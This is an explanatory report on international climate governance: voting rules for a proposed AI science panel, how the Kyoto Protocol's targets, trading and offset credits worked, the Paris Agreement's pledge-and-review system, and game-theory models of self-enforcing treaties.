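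- **February, on the panel's members:** 117 of 119 votes in favour, or 98%. The list would have passed easily.
- **November, on the Russian resolution:** 79 of 136 votes in favour, or 58%. The text would have failed by 12 votes.

So the two-thirds rule would stop a handful of governments from blocking everyone else, and a narrow majority from imposing a text on a large minority. But a government that has lost a vote on a finding is free to reject it. The US and its allies might accept a panel more readily under this rule, but they would also find it easier to ignore its findings.

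### The case against having a panel

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that has long criticised the IPCC, opposes creating a similar body for AI. Such opponents fear that an official consensus will become a pretext for regulation and discourage dissent. The danger is greater in a young field, where the majority view is more likely to be wrong.

The IPCC's history only partly supports this. Its first report did not lead to extensive regulation, and outsiders have been able to challenge and correct the panel. But the panel helped spread an implausible scenario of very high emissions throughout a field of research. An AI panel could spread an implausible forecast in the same way, especially if it relied on one group's measurements.

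Opponents also have to say what governments should use instead. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without a panel, their officials would have to rely on what the companies tell them or on what larger governments choose to share. The United States loses less than almost any other country if the panel fails, because the companies are based there and it can afford its own experts.

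## Why did Kyoto's binding targets underdeliver?

A scientific panel can tell governments how much warming to expect, but it can't oblige them to prevent it. The Kyoto Protocol was the first treaty that tried to oblige them, by setting legal limits on countries' emissions. Every country that stayed in the protocol met its target, yet world emissions kept rising. This was partly because the countries with limits produced too small a share of the world's emissions, and partly because many of the limits were easy to meet.

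### What governments settled in 1992

Kyoto took its basic structure from the UNFCCC, which diplomats finished in 15 months, according to United Nations University. The UNFCCC set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country should protect the climate, but those that did more to cause the problem and can afford more should do more. The preamble in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* explains that developed countries had produced most of the emissions so far, while developing countries emitted little per person and would need to emit more as they grew.

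To apply the principle, the negotiators had to decide which countries were developed, so they listed them in Annex I. The list named the 1992 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and most of Europe's former communist states. These countries agreed to a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The other countries had to report their emissions but did not have to limit them.

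Nobody could add a country to Kyoto's list of countries with binding targets without its consent. South Korea stayed off the list even though it had joined the OECD in 1996. Singapore and Qatar also stayed off, although both became richer than many countries on it. A treaty that named today's leading AI countries would have the same problem, probably sooner.

The UNFCCC also allowed its members to adopt protocols later, so they could agree on principles first and negotiate limits afterward. At COP1, in 1995, they judged that the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels was inadequate and began negotiating limits. They decided in advance that developing countries would take on no new commitments.

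### How the targets worked

Kyoto set limits for 38 industrialised countries. Each limit covered the five years from 2008 to 2012 together, so one cold winter would not put a country in breach. The text published by the United Nations (1997) defines a country's allowance, or "assigned amount", as follows:

allowance = target percentage × 1990 emissions × 5

Countries bargained over their Kyoto limits, which were set as percentages of base-year emissions: 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan and Canada, 100% for Russia and Ukraine, and 108% for Australia. Together, the limits were supposed to bring these and other participating countries' total emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels. They covered six gases but left out international flights and shipping.

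At the end of the period, a country had to hand in one unit for every tonne it had emitted. If its allowance was too small, it could get more units in several ways:

- **Emissions trading:** buying spare allowances from another country with a target.
- **Joint Implementation:** paying for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target. The host gave up an allowance for each credit it issued.
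- **The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM):** buying credits from projects in countries without targets.

Countries could also earn units for carbon their forests absorbed, and save unused allowances for the next period. Groups could pool their targets, as 15 EU countries did. Within the EU's total, Germany accepted a 21% cut while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%.

A country that missed its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne it emitted. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. A ten-member enforcement branch judged such cases. But the protocol required an amendment to make penalties binding. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a draft decision for the members' first meeting, proposed that members adopt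 the penalties immediately and consider an amendment later, but they never passed one.

The main problem was that nobody could change a country's target without its written consent, and an amendment would not have solved this. A country expecting a deduction could bargain for a larger allowance to make up for it. It could also refuse a target for the next period, leaving nothing to deduct from.

### Japan's account

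Japan emitted more than in 1990 but still met its target of emitting 6% less. The figures below show how this was possible. They are yearly averages for 2008 to 2012, based on *Japan's Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Achievements Status for Emission Targets*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

| | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Share of base year |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 1,261 | 100% |
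| Allowance | 1,186 | 94% |
| Actual emissions | 1,278 | 101.4% |
| Absorbed by forests and other sinks | −49 | −3.9% |
| Units bought abroad | −74 | −5.9% |
| Result | 1,155 | 91.6% |

Buying emissions units took Japan from about 43 million tonnes a year over its Kyoto limit to 31 million under. The government bought about a quarter of the units and power companies bought the rest. The 2009 recession also helped Japan meet its limit, according to The Japan Times' *Japan meets Kyoto goal via credit buys* (2013).

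*Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) reports that more than half of the units Japan held by the end of 2013 were other countries' spare allowances. Many came from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia, which had allowances to spare because their economies had shrunk after 1990. These countries promised to spend the money from the sales on cutting emissions at home.

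### Full compliance and hot air

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part to the end. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their allowances, but all 36 complied once trading was counted. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target.

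Most of the surplus was "hot air". Heavy industry in the former communist countries collapsed after 1990, and by 1997 their annual emissions had fallen by 2.2 billion tonnes. Kyoto measured targets against emissions in 1990 or earlier, so it gave these countries allowances for factories that had already closed. The negotiators knew this and expected the United States to buy much of the surplus.

Hot air explains nearly all of Kyoto's compliance, though critics often say it explains all of it. The group's emissions were 2.4 billion tonnes below its limit, and they would still have been slightly below it without the 2.2 billion tonnes of hot air. Generous rules on forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion tonnes. The financial crisis also happened to help, since developed countries' emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

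Taking part would not by itself have made the targets demanding for the United States and Canada, because the hot air would have covered both countries' excess emissions. Morel and Shishlov estimate that with both countries taking part and no hot air, the group would have exceeded its limit by 1.2 billion tonnes a year. The CDM supplied only about 0.3 billion tonnes of credits a year, so the group would have had to make up most of the difference with real cuts.

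### What the treaty itself changed

A country can meet its target even if the target had no effect on what it did, so economists have estimated Kyoto's effect by comparing countries that had targets with similar countries that did not. Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso found in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (2016) that targets measurably reduced CO2 emissions. Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that they reduced greenhouse gas emissions by about 7%. But Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little evidence of any effect when they examined the large emitters individually in 2017.

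The last two studies used related methods. They combined countries without targets into an artificial comparison country whose emissions had matched those of a country with a target before Kyoto, then checked whether the two diverged afterward. Almost every rich country had a target, so there is no good match for Germany or Japan. The results therefore depend heavily on which countries and years a researcher chooses, and an effect anywhere between zero and 7% is plausible.

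Some of the emissions that countries cut at home may have moved abroad. If a steel mill closes in Belgium and Belgians import the same steel from China, the emissions counted under Belgium's Kyoto target fall but global emissions don't. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested this in 2012 by estimating 40 countries' carbon footprints, which count emissions from making imports but not exports. Because countries that ratify a climate treaty may differ from others in ways that also affect emissions, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of a country's general willingness to join treaties. They found that Kyoto targets had cut domestic emissions by about 7% but had not reduced footprints.

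That result probably overstates how much industry moved because of Kyoto. The data cover 1995 to 2007, ending before the target period began, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which encouraged firms to manufacture there regardless of carbon rules. Morel and Shishlov also found that industrial output in the Western countries with targets rose by 2.9% between 1990 and 2010, while industry's direct emissions fell by 20.6%. This suggests that industry as a whole had not left, though its most polluting branches may have. The same countries' CO2 footprints grew by 5.9% between 1990 and 2011, so the cuts recorded in their Kyoto accounts certainly overstate what they achieved.

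### Were the project credits real?

A CDM project earned credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without it. Suppose a wind farm in India replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes a year. Its owner can sell 100,000 credits, and a company in Spain can use them to emit 100,000 tonnes more, so total emissions stay the same. But if the owner would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits represent no cut, and total emissions rise by 100,000 tonnes.

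Nobody can observe the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project, and both the buyer and the seller of credits gain when it is too high. The protocol therefore required independent auditors to certify that cuts were "additional", meaning they would not have happened otherwise. But the project developers chose and paid the auditors.

In 2016 Martin Cames and colleagues assessed the CDM for the European Commission and judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver additional emissions cuts of the size claimed. They assessed projects by type, based on their costs and the rules for calculating credits. Raphael Calel and colleagues later measured the problem more directly for Indian wind farms. They found that at least 52% of the credits went to farms that were more profitable than others built without credits, so investors would very likely have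 built them anyway.

Industrial gas projects, which had produced about 55% of all CDM credits by 2014, had a different flaw: their credits could be worth far more than the cuts cost. Many projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste product of refrigerant manufacture that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of CO2. The cuts were mostly real, but Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some factories had produced more of the waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it.

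Anja Kollmuss and colleagues concluded in 2015 that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably represented no additional emissions cuts. A host country lost one of its own allowances for each credit it issued, which should have made false credits less likely, but countries with surplus allowances ("hot air") had little use for the ones they lost. Russia and Ukraine, which both had such surpluses, issued over 90% of the credits. For cuts at nitric acid plants, Ukraine used the loosest baselines it could, while France, which had few allowances to spare, used strict ones.

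As a group, the countries would have met their Kyoto target without the Clean Development Mechanism, so false credits did not change overall compliance. They did more damage to the case for paying for emissions cuts abroad, which had been one of Kyoto's main attractions.

### Explanations for the weak results

Many accounts blame the United States. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001 because it exempted China and India and would, he said, harm the economy. The US rejection and Canada's later withdrawal cut the share of world emissions under Kyoto's targets from 39% to 24%, on 2010 figures. Kyoto also needed ratification by Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so the protocol could not enter into force without at least one of them. Once the United States had refused, the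 other members needed Russia to ratify and were in no position to take back its surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air". Russia ratified in 2004, arguably in return for EU support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

The lack of limits on China and India did more to keep world emissions rising, since China alone produced most of the growth in CO2. The missing Chinese target does not explain Kyoto's failure, however, because China would have accepted one in 1997 only if it left ample room for growth, and such a target might have created more hot air. The better criticism is that neither the UNFCCC nor Kyoto specified an income or emissions level at which a country would have to take on a limit.

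Canada's exit showed how weak the penalties were. It was 728 million tonnes over its allowance when it gave notice in December 2011, by Morel and Shishlov's calculation, which covers the full five years. Its government claimed that staying would cost $14 billion. They put the minimum cost at $70 million to $80 million, because by 2014 a credit cost about 10 cents. That comparison is unfair to the government, since credits still cost several euros in 2011 and nobody could be sure that the price would collapse. But Canada could have waited until 2015 to buy them. Instead it left with a year's notice, as the protocol allowed, and paid no penalty. (Why countries leave treaties, and what might stop them, is a question for game theory.)

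The targets also covered too short a period. A power station runs for about 40 years, but a company planning one in 2005 knew Kyoto's limits only up to 2012. Governments didn't settle targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020, until three weeks before it began. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took on no targets for that period. The other members restricted access to Kyoto credits for countries without targets, as Ninomiya and Kuriyama (2013) explained, but such countries have little use for credits. The amendment containing the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

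The weak penalties and the easy targets were connected, because legal force kept few countries to a target they found expensive. Morel and Shishlov call that force "rather limited and virtual in practice". The United States, Canada and Japan would all have had to make large cuts at home to meet their targets. The United States never ratified, Canada left, and Japan bought emission units and then refused another target. The EU's 15 members would have complied as a group even without the units they bought, but they had a head start, because East German industry had collapsed and Britain had begun switching from coal to gas before 1997.

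### What Kyoto left behind

Kyoto's defenders point to its system for reporting emissions. Every country with a target had to set up a national system for estimating emissions using methods accepted by the IPCC, and expert teams reviewed the results. Enforcement of these reporting rules did work. In late 2011, Ukraine lost the right to transfer credits abroad after reviewers found its emissions figures incomplete and poorly documented. It regained the right in 2012. Losing access to the market had an immediate financial cost, unlike the deduction from a future allowance that countries faced for missing their targets.

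*Dōmo arigatō Kyoto* (Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) argues that Kyoto's direct effect on emissions is unclear, but that its standards for monitoring emissions and certifying projects probably prepared the way for later climate policy. The paper attributes most of the effect on emissions to domestic policies, above all the EU's emissions trading system. That partly supports the defence of Kyoto, because the EU created the system to help meet its Kyoto target and connected it to Kyoto's registries. Companies in the system became the main buyers of project credits. China, the largest seller, drew on its CDM experience when it opened trial carbon markets in 2013.

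The case for Kyoto's emissions accounting is stronger than the one for its credits. Governments need reliable emissions figures under any climate agreement, and the accounting systems outlasted Kyoto's targets. The Paris Agreement also has a successor to the CDM, with stricter rules on baselines. But some CDM projects can transfer to the new mechanism, so buyers still have to ask whether the cuts would have happened anyway.

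## Do voluntary pledges under Paris work better than binding targets?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target and reports on its progress, and nobody can penalise it for falling short. This design brought in China, India and, for a time, the United States, none of which ever had a binding limit under the Kyoto Protocol. But the pledges have been modest, and most of the large economies in the G20 are not on course to meet theirs for 2030. Paris has probably still done better than another treaty with binding targets like Kyoto's would have, mainly because so few governments would have joined one.

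### What collapsed at Copenhagen

In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first period, with a deadline at COP15 in Copenhagen in December 2009. They negotiated on two tracks. One dealt with new Kyoto targets, which would again bind only rich countries and leave out the United States. The other covered every member of the UNFCCC. Most developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, while most rich ones wanted a single treaty that included the United States and China. By the middle of 2009 the main draft ran to about 200 pages, with many square brackets marking wording that negotiators hadn't agreed on.

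On the second day of the Copenhagen conference, the *Guardian* published a leaked draft agreement by the Danish hosts. Many poorer countries took it as proof that a few governments were writing the deal without them. On the last day, some two dozen leaders and ministers negotiated a new text of about three pages, the Copenhagen Accord, and President Obama settled its main points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

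Earlier drafts had said that the world should halve its emissions by 2050 and that rich countries should cut theirs by 80%. The writer Mark Lynas, who was in the room with the Maldives delegation, reported that China insisted on removing both figures, even though the 80% applied only to others. China had reason to object because the two targets together imply a limit for everyone else. Suppose rich countries emitted 50 of the world's 100 units. Meeting both targets would cut the total to 50 and rich countries' emissions to 10. The rest of the world could then emit only 40, a fifth less than before, while its economies were still growing.

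When the accord reached the full conference, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few other countries refused to accept it. Without consensus, the conference only "took note" of the accord, which therefore had no legal standing. Vasilopoulos reported that no COP failed in this way again until Antalya in 2026.

### From a list of pledges to a treaty

One provision of the accord worked anyway. It asked countries to submit their own targets or actions for 2020 by the end of January 2010. The United States pledged a 17% cut from 2005 levels, and China pledged to lower its CO2 emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45%. Within months, countries producing about 80% of the world's emissions had submitted targets or actions, compared with the 24% of emissions that Kyoto's targets ended up covering.

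Governments then built a treaty around the list of pledges. They brought the pledges into the official UN process in Cancún in 2010. In Durban the next year, they agreed to negotiate a deal with legal force for all countries, which ended Kyoto's division between countries with targets and those without. In Warsaw in 2013, they asked every country to prepare a "contribution", a word they chose because large developing countries would not accept "commitment". The United States and China announced theirs together in November 2014. More than 180 countries had submitted one by the end of the Paris conference, where negotiators did not have to bargain over any country's number.

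US law also shaped the text. A treaty with a binding emissions target would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and President Obama had no chance of getting it. On the final afternoon of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" cut their total emissions, instead of the "should" they had expected. The conference staff announced the change to "should" as a correction of a typing error, and nobody objected. Obama then joined without Senate approval on the grounds that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States, as Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, explained to Carbon Brief.

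### What countries must do and what they may choose

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, and parts of it do bind its members, but the binding parts concern procedure:

| | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Submitting a pledge (NDC) | Binding, every five years |
| Taking measures at home that aim to meet it | Binding |
| Reporting emissions and progress | Binding, every two years for most countries |
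| The size and type of the target | Each country decides |
| Meeting the target | Not binding |

Each new pledge is also supposed to go further than the last. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) calls this a requirement, but the treaty says a new pledge "will" represent a progression, which many lawyers read as an expectation, weaker than "shall". The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in its 2025 opinion and found that countries are not free to pledge as little as they like.

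A committee of 12 experts looks into cases where a country submits no pledge or no report. The agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can ask for an explanation and offer help. It has no authority to judge whether a pledge is large enough.

### One cycle, from pledge to pledge

Britain combines a voluntary pledge under Paris with binding domestic law. In December 2020 it pledged in its NDC to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. Its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, judged in 2024 that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts it still needed. The government had to respond under British law, though not under the Paris Agreement.

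Next, a country submits a transparency report on its emissions and its progress toward its pledge. Outside experts review the report, and other governments can then question the country in an open session. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. By late October 2026, 137 parties, with about 85% of the world's emissions, had submitted one, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) from WAM, the United Arab Emirates' news agency.

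The global stocktake then assesses countries' combined progress. Evidence gathering for the first stocktake began in 2021, followed by a year of technical discussions among experts and governments and a political decision at COP28 in Dubai in December 2023. In that decision, governments acknowledged that the world was off track and called on countries to help triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of energy-efficiency improvement by 2030. They also called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, a phrase no earlier COP had agreed on. But the treaty limits the stocktake to collective progress, so the decision did not single out any country to do more. The first transparency reports were not due until a year later, so the stocktake had to rely on older and less complete information. Two rounds of reports will be available for the 2028 stocktake.

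Countries then submit new pledges that are supposed to take account of the stocktake. Britain, for example, pledged in January 2025 to cut emissions by at least 81% by 2035. Only 13 of 195 parties met the deadline of 10 February 2025. The UN gave the rest until the end of September, by which time 60 had submitted or announced a target for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. By 18 November 2026, 167 had new pledges. Among the G20, only Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had no new plan with a 2035 target, according to the Mail & Guardian's report on UNEP's 2026 assessment.

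According to WAM, 90% of the parties with new pledges said that the stocktake had informed them. Whether they changed their targets is a better test, because such a claim is easy to make. COPs have repeatedly asked countries to strengthen their 2030 targets, but in the latest round Mexico was the only G20 member that did.

### Has Paris lowered the forecast?

UNEP's projections of warming this century have changed little in the past two years:

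| UNEP report | Current policies | Pledges met in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3 to 3.5 °C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, in Tạp chí Môi trường, a Vietnamese environmental magazine. That was UNEP's 2015 estimate of warming if countries kept their first pledges. The like-for-like improvement since then is therefore 0.4 to 0.9 °C. Projected warming under existing policies seems to have fallen by a similar amount. In December 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a project run by several research institutes, estimated that the policies then in force would lead to 3.6 °C.

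Diplomats sometimes overstate how far expected warming has fallen. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the decision that COP31 failed to adopt, said that it had fallen from "more than 4°C according to some projections" to around 2.6 °C. Projections above 4 °C generally assumed no further climate policy, while the 2.6 °C figure assumes that every country meets its pledge, so part of the claimed progress comes from replacing a pessimistic assumption with an optimistic one.

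UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections of warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Some evidence supports this. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year after that, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. UNEP also reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found, for example, that those aimed at power generation had cut emissions by 9% on average. But the success of these policies doesn't prove that the agreement caused them. Fossil CO2 emissions had already levelled off in 2014 and 2015, before the agreement existed. Solar capacity has since grown seven times as fast as UNEP's 2015 report expected, largely because panels became much cheaper, and their price was already falling quickly long before Paris.

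Recent pledges have done little to lower projected warming. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1 °C of that year's improvement in the projection to changes in its method, projected that the US withdrawal would cancel another 0.1 °C, and concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". A year later, projected warming under the pledges had gone back up. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) attributes the rise to the US exit and revised estimates of past emissions, and says the pledges submitted in the meantime made a negligible difference.

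Economists could compare countries that joined Kyoto with countries that didn't, but they have no such comparison group for Paris because nearly every country joined. That wide membership is the agreement's main achievement, but it means nobody can say with much confidence what else the agreement has achieved.

### Participation, depth and compliance

A climate agreement's effect depends on how many emissions it covers, how deep a cut its members promise, and how much of that cut they deliver:

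global cut = share of emissions covered × promised cut × share of the promise delivered

Suppose a strict treaty covers 25% of the world's emissions, and its members promise to cut theirs to 20% below what they would have been without the agreement. If they deliver the full cut, global emissions will be 5% lower than they would have been. A loose treaty achieves about the same if it covers 85% of emissions and its members promise a 10% cut but deliver only three-fifths of it. Neither design is better in principle, so the comparison depends on the actual coverage, the size of the promised cuts and how much of them members deliver.

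Participation is much higher under Paris than under binding targets. Even without the United States, Paris members produce more than four-fifths of the world's emissions. The new pledges cover about 70% of emissions because some members have not submitted one.

Even on the most generous measure, countries have pledged roughly half of the emissions cuts needed by 2035 to stay below 2 °C, the less ambitious of their goals. *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the UNFCCC secretariat's review of the pledges. If countries carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% if poorer countries also get the help on which some pledges depend. The headline compares the 6% with the 60% cut that would keep warming to about 1.5 °C. That is the strictest standard available, and UNEP now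 considers it out of reach without a sizeable overshoot. The secretariat's figure for staying below 2 °C is a 37% cut. UNEP finds a smaller gap because it starts from 2025 and uses newer scenarios. It estimates that the pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, while its 2 °C scenario requires 24%, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

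Kyoto's targets were not clearly deeper, given how much hot air they contained.

**Compliance.** All 36 countries that stayed in Kyoto met their binding targets, with the help of emissions trading. Under Paris, UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. This comparison favors binding targets, but compliance also depends on how demanding the targets are. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. India, for example, will probably meet its target for emissions per unit of economic output while its total emissions keep rising.

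George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The compliance rate also improves when the worst performers leave. Kyoto's perfect compliance record excludes Canada, which withdrew before the final accounts. In 2026 UNEP found that the gap between the world's pledges and its policies had narrowed, mostly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge, which the United States was going to miss by a wide margin.

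Binding targets therefore have a better compliance record but have achieved little. A treaty with Paris's membership and binding cuts deep enough to meet the 2 °C goal would work better than either approach, but governments rejected that option at Copenhagen.

### Does reviewing pledges make people keep them?

The Paris design relies on publicity. A government that has to report its progress to others may try harder, if only to avoid embarrassment. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Volunteers played in groups for real money, which they could keep or contribute to the group's protection against a shared loss. Each group first agreed on a collective target, then the players announced individual pledges, and finally they decided how much to contribute. Players reviewed one another's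 behaviour in only some of the groups.

Review raised the groups' targets and the players' pledges more than it raised their contributions. Where contributions did rise, the increase was small.

The volunteers in the laboratory game had no voters, courts or newspapers to answer to. The game also left out the way a government's pledge can encourage companies to make investments that lower the cost of keeping it. But the game's results are much like the UN's figures, in which nearly every government says the stocktake influenced its plans and hardly any raised its 2030 target.

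### Whose promises do experts believe?

For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), Dannenberg, David Victor and Marcel Lumkowsky asked more than 800 experts and diplomats who follow the negotiations how ambitious various pledges were and how likely governments were to keep them. The respondents rated Europe's pledges highest on both counts. Countries with more ambitious pledges generally seemed more credible, which is surprising because bold promises should be harder to keep. The researchers attribute this to political institutions, since governments with stable and effective ones can both promise more and deliver more.

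Yet the EU isn't among the six that UNEP expects to meet their 2030 targets. The two findings are consistent if the experts were judging how seriously a government would try. A country that promises a 50% cut and achieves 45% breaks its pledge but still does far more for the climate than one that meets a target allowing its emissions to grow.

Long-range pledges deserve the most suspicion. In 2023 Rogelj and colleagues graded 35 net-zero targets on whether they were legally binding, came with an implementation plan, and were backed by policies already cutting emissions. The researchers had low confidence in about nine-tenths of them. UNEP's most optimistic warming projection, 2.1 °C, depends on net-zero targets like these. The equivalent figure in 2021 was 2.2 °C, so five more years of net-zero announcements have barely changed it.

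### The American exits

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and it has left twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but a member can't give notice in its first three years. The US gave notice on 4 November 2019 and left a year later, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden began the process of rejoining on his first day in office, and the US became a member again 30 days later. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The three-year bar no longer applied, so the US left on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received its notice.

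The United States was therefore a party to Paris for nearly nine years in total, but never to Kyoto. However, because Paris imposes few legal obligations, Obama could join without the Senate's approval and Trump could leave the same way. Investors and other governments can't rely much on a pledge that changes with each election.

Trump's order of 7 January 2026 went further, because it included the UNFCCC itself. His administration called the 66 bodies on its list "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). No country had tried to leave the UNFCCC before. Withdrawal requires a year's notice from the day the UN Secretary-General receives it, so the United States could not leave before January 2027.

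It is unsettled whether a US president can withdraw from the UNFCCC alone. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, but the US Constitution sets out no procedure for leaving a treaty, only for joining one. The Supreme Court declined to rule on the question in 1979, when Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator who helped to design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that presidents have left treaties on their own and that most lawyers accept this. Congress could pass a law to stop a president from doing so, as it has for NATO, but she thought that politically unlikely.

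In the short run the order changed little, because the United States had already stopped attending meetings, paying its dues and reporting its emissions. Those dues had made up about 22% of the UNFCCC's core budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, said the exit would have seriously threatened the climate treaties ten years earlier but no longer did.

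Rejoining the Paris Agreement could be harder for the United States than it was in 2021. Only members of the UNFCCC can belong to the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the parent treaty first. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent to the UNFCCC still holds. If so, the United States could rejoin the UNFCCC 90 days after applying and the Paris Agreement 30 days after a further application. Otherwise, rejoining the UNFCCC would require 67 votes in the Senate. No court has tested Galbraith's theory, and Depledge thinks there is no way back.

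## What would make it rational for a country to cooperate?

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol without penalty, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Because countries can leave, a treaty lasts only if each member prefers to keep it, given what the others do. Economists call such a treaty a *self-enforcing agreement*. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled these treaties in two ways and found both times that they could achieve little more than countries would without a treaty.

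### A treaty among ten countries

Suppose there are N identical countries, and each either cuts its emissions or doesn't. Cutting costs the country c and gives a benefit b to every country, itself included, where

b < c < Nb

A country therefore loses if it is the only one to cut emissions, although the world gains. Barrett (1998) used an all-or-nothing choice like this in *A Theory of International Cooperation* to work out when a treaty can keep every country in.

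Countries first decide whether to join the treaty, and the members then decide together whether to cut emissions. Outsiders consider only their own payoff, so they never cut. If k members cut, each gets kb − c, where b is the benefit to each country from one country's cut and c is the cost to a country of cutting. If the members don't cut, each gets nothing. Members therefore cut only if kb is at least c, and the treaty settles at the smallest k that meets this condition.

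At that size, if one member leaves, cutting emissions is no longer worthwhile for the rest, so they stop, and the country that left gains nothing. In a larger treaty, a member can leave knowing that the others will keep cutting. It gives up b and saves c, so it leaves.

Let N = 10, b = 1 and c = 3.5. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5, which is a loss, so the treaty needs four. Each of the four gets 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gets 4. The total gain is 26, but if all ten countries cut, it would be 65. Other costs give these results:

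| Cost of cutting (c) | Members (k) | Total gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When cutting emissions costs 9.5, all ten countries join because none benefits unless all take part. But the treaty is then worth only 5. Barrett concluded that a treaty can get nearly every country to cooperate fully only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

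Real countries can also choose how much to cut emissions, which makes cooperation harder. If the cost of each further cut rises steadily, a treaty that adds members also has to demand more of each, which gives them more reason to leave. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found that under these conditions only groups of two or three identical countries are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the price that is best for the world.

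### Repeated play and matching promises

Countries deal with one another year after year, so they could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone cheats. In theory, this threat can keep any number of patient countries cooperating. Barrett objected that they wouldn't carry it out. Suppose all ten countries are cutting at a cost of 3.5 each and one stops. The other nine still get 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 each if they carry on, but nothing if they punish the cheat by stopping too, so they will probably forgive it. At a cost of 9.5, they would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so the threat is believable. Repeated dealings therefore leave the earlier condition for cooperation unchanged.

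Even if countries always obeyed the treaties they joined, they could still decline to join, or give notice and leave, as Canada did. Barrett therefore thought that the main difficulty was deterring free riders, and that a treaty that did this would have little trouble getting its members to comply.

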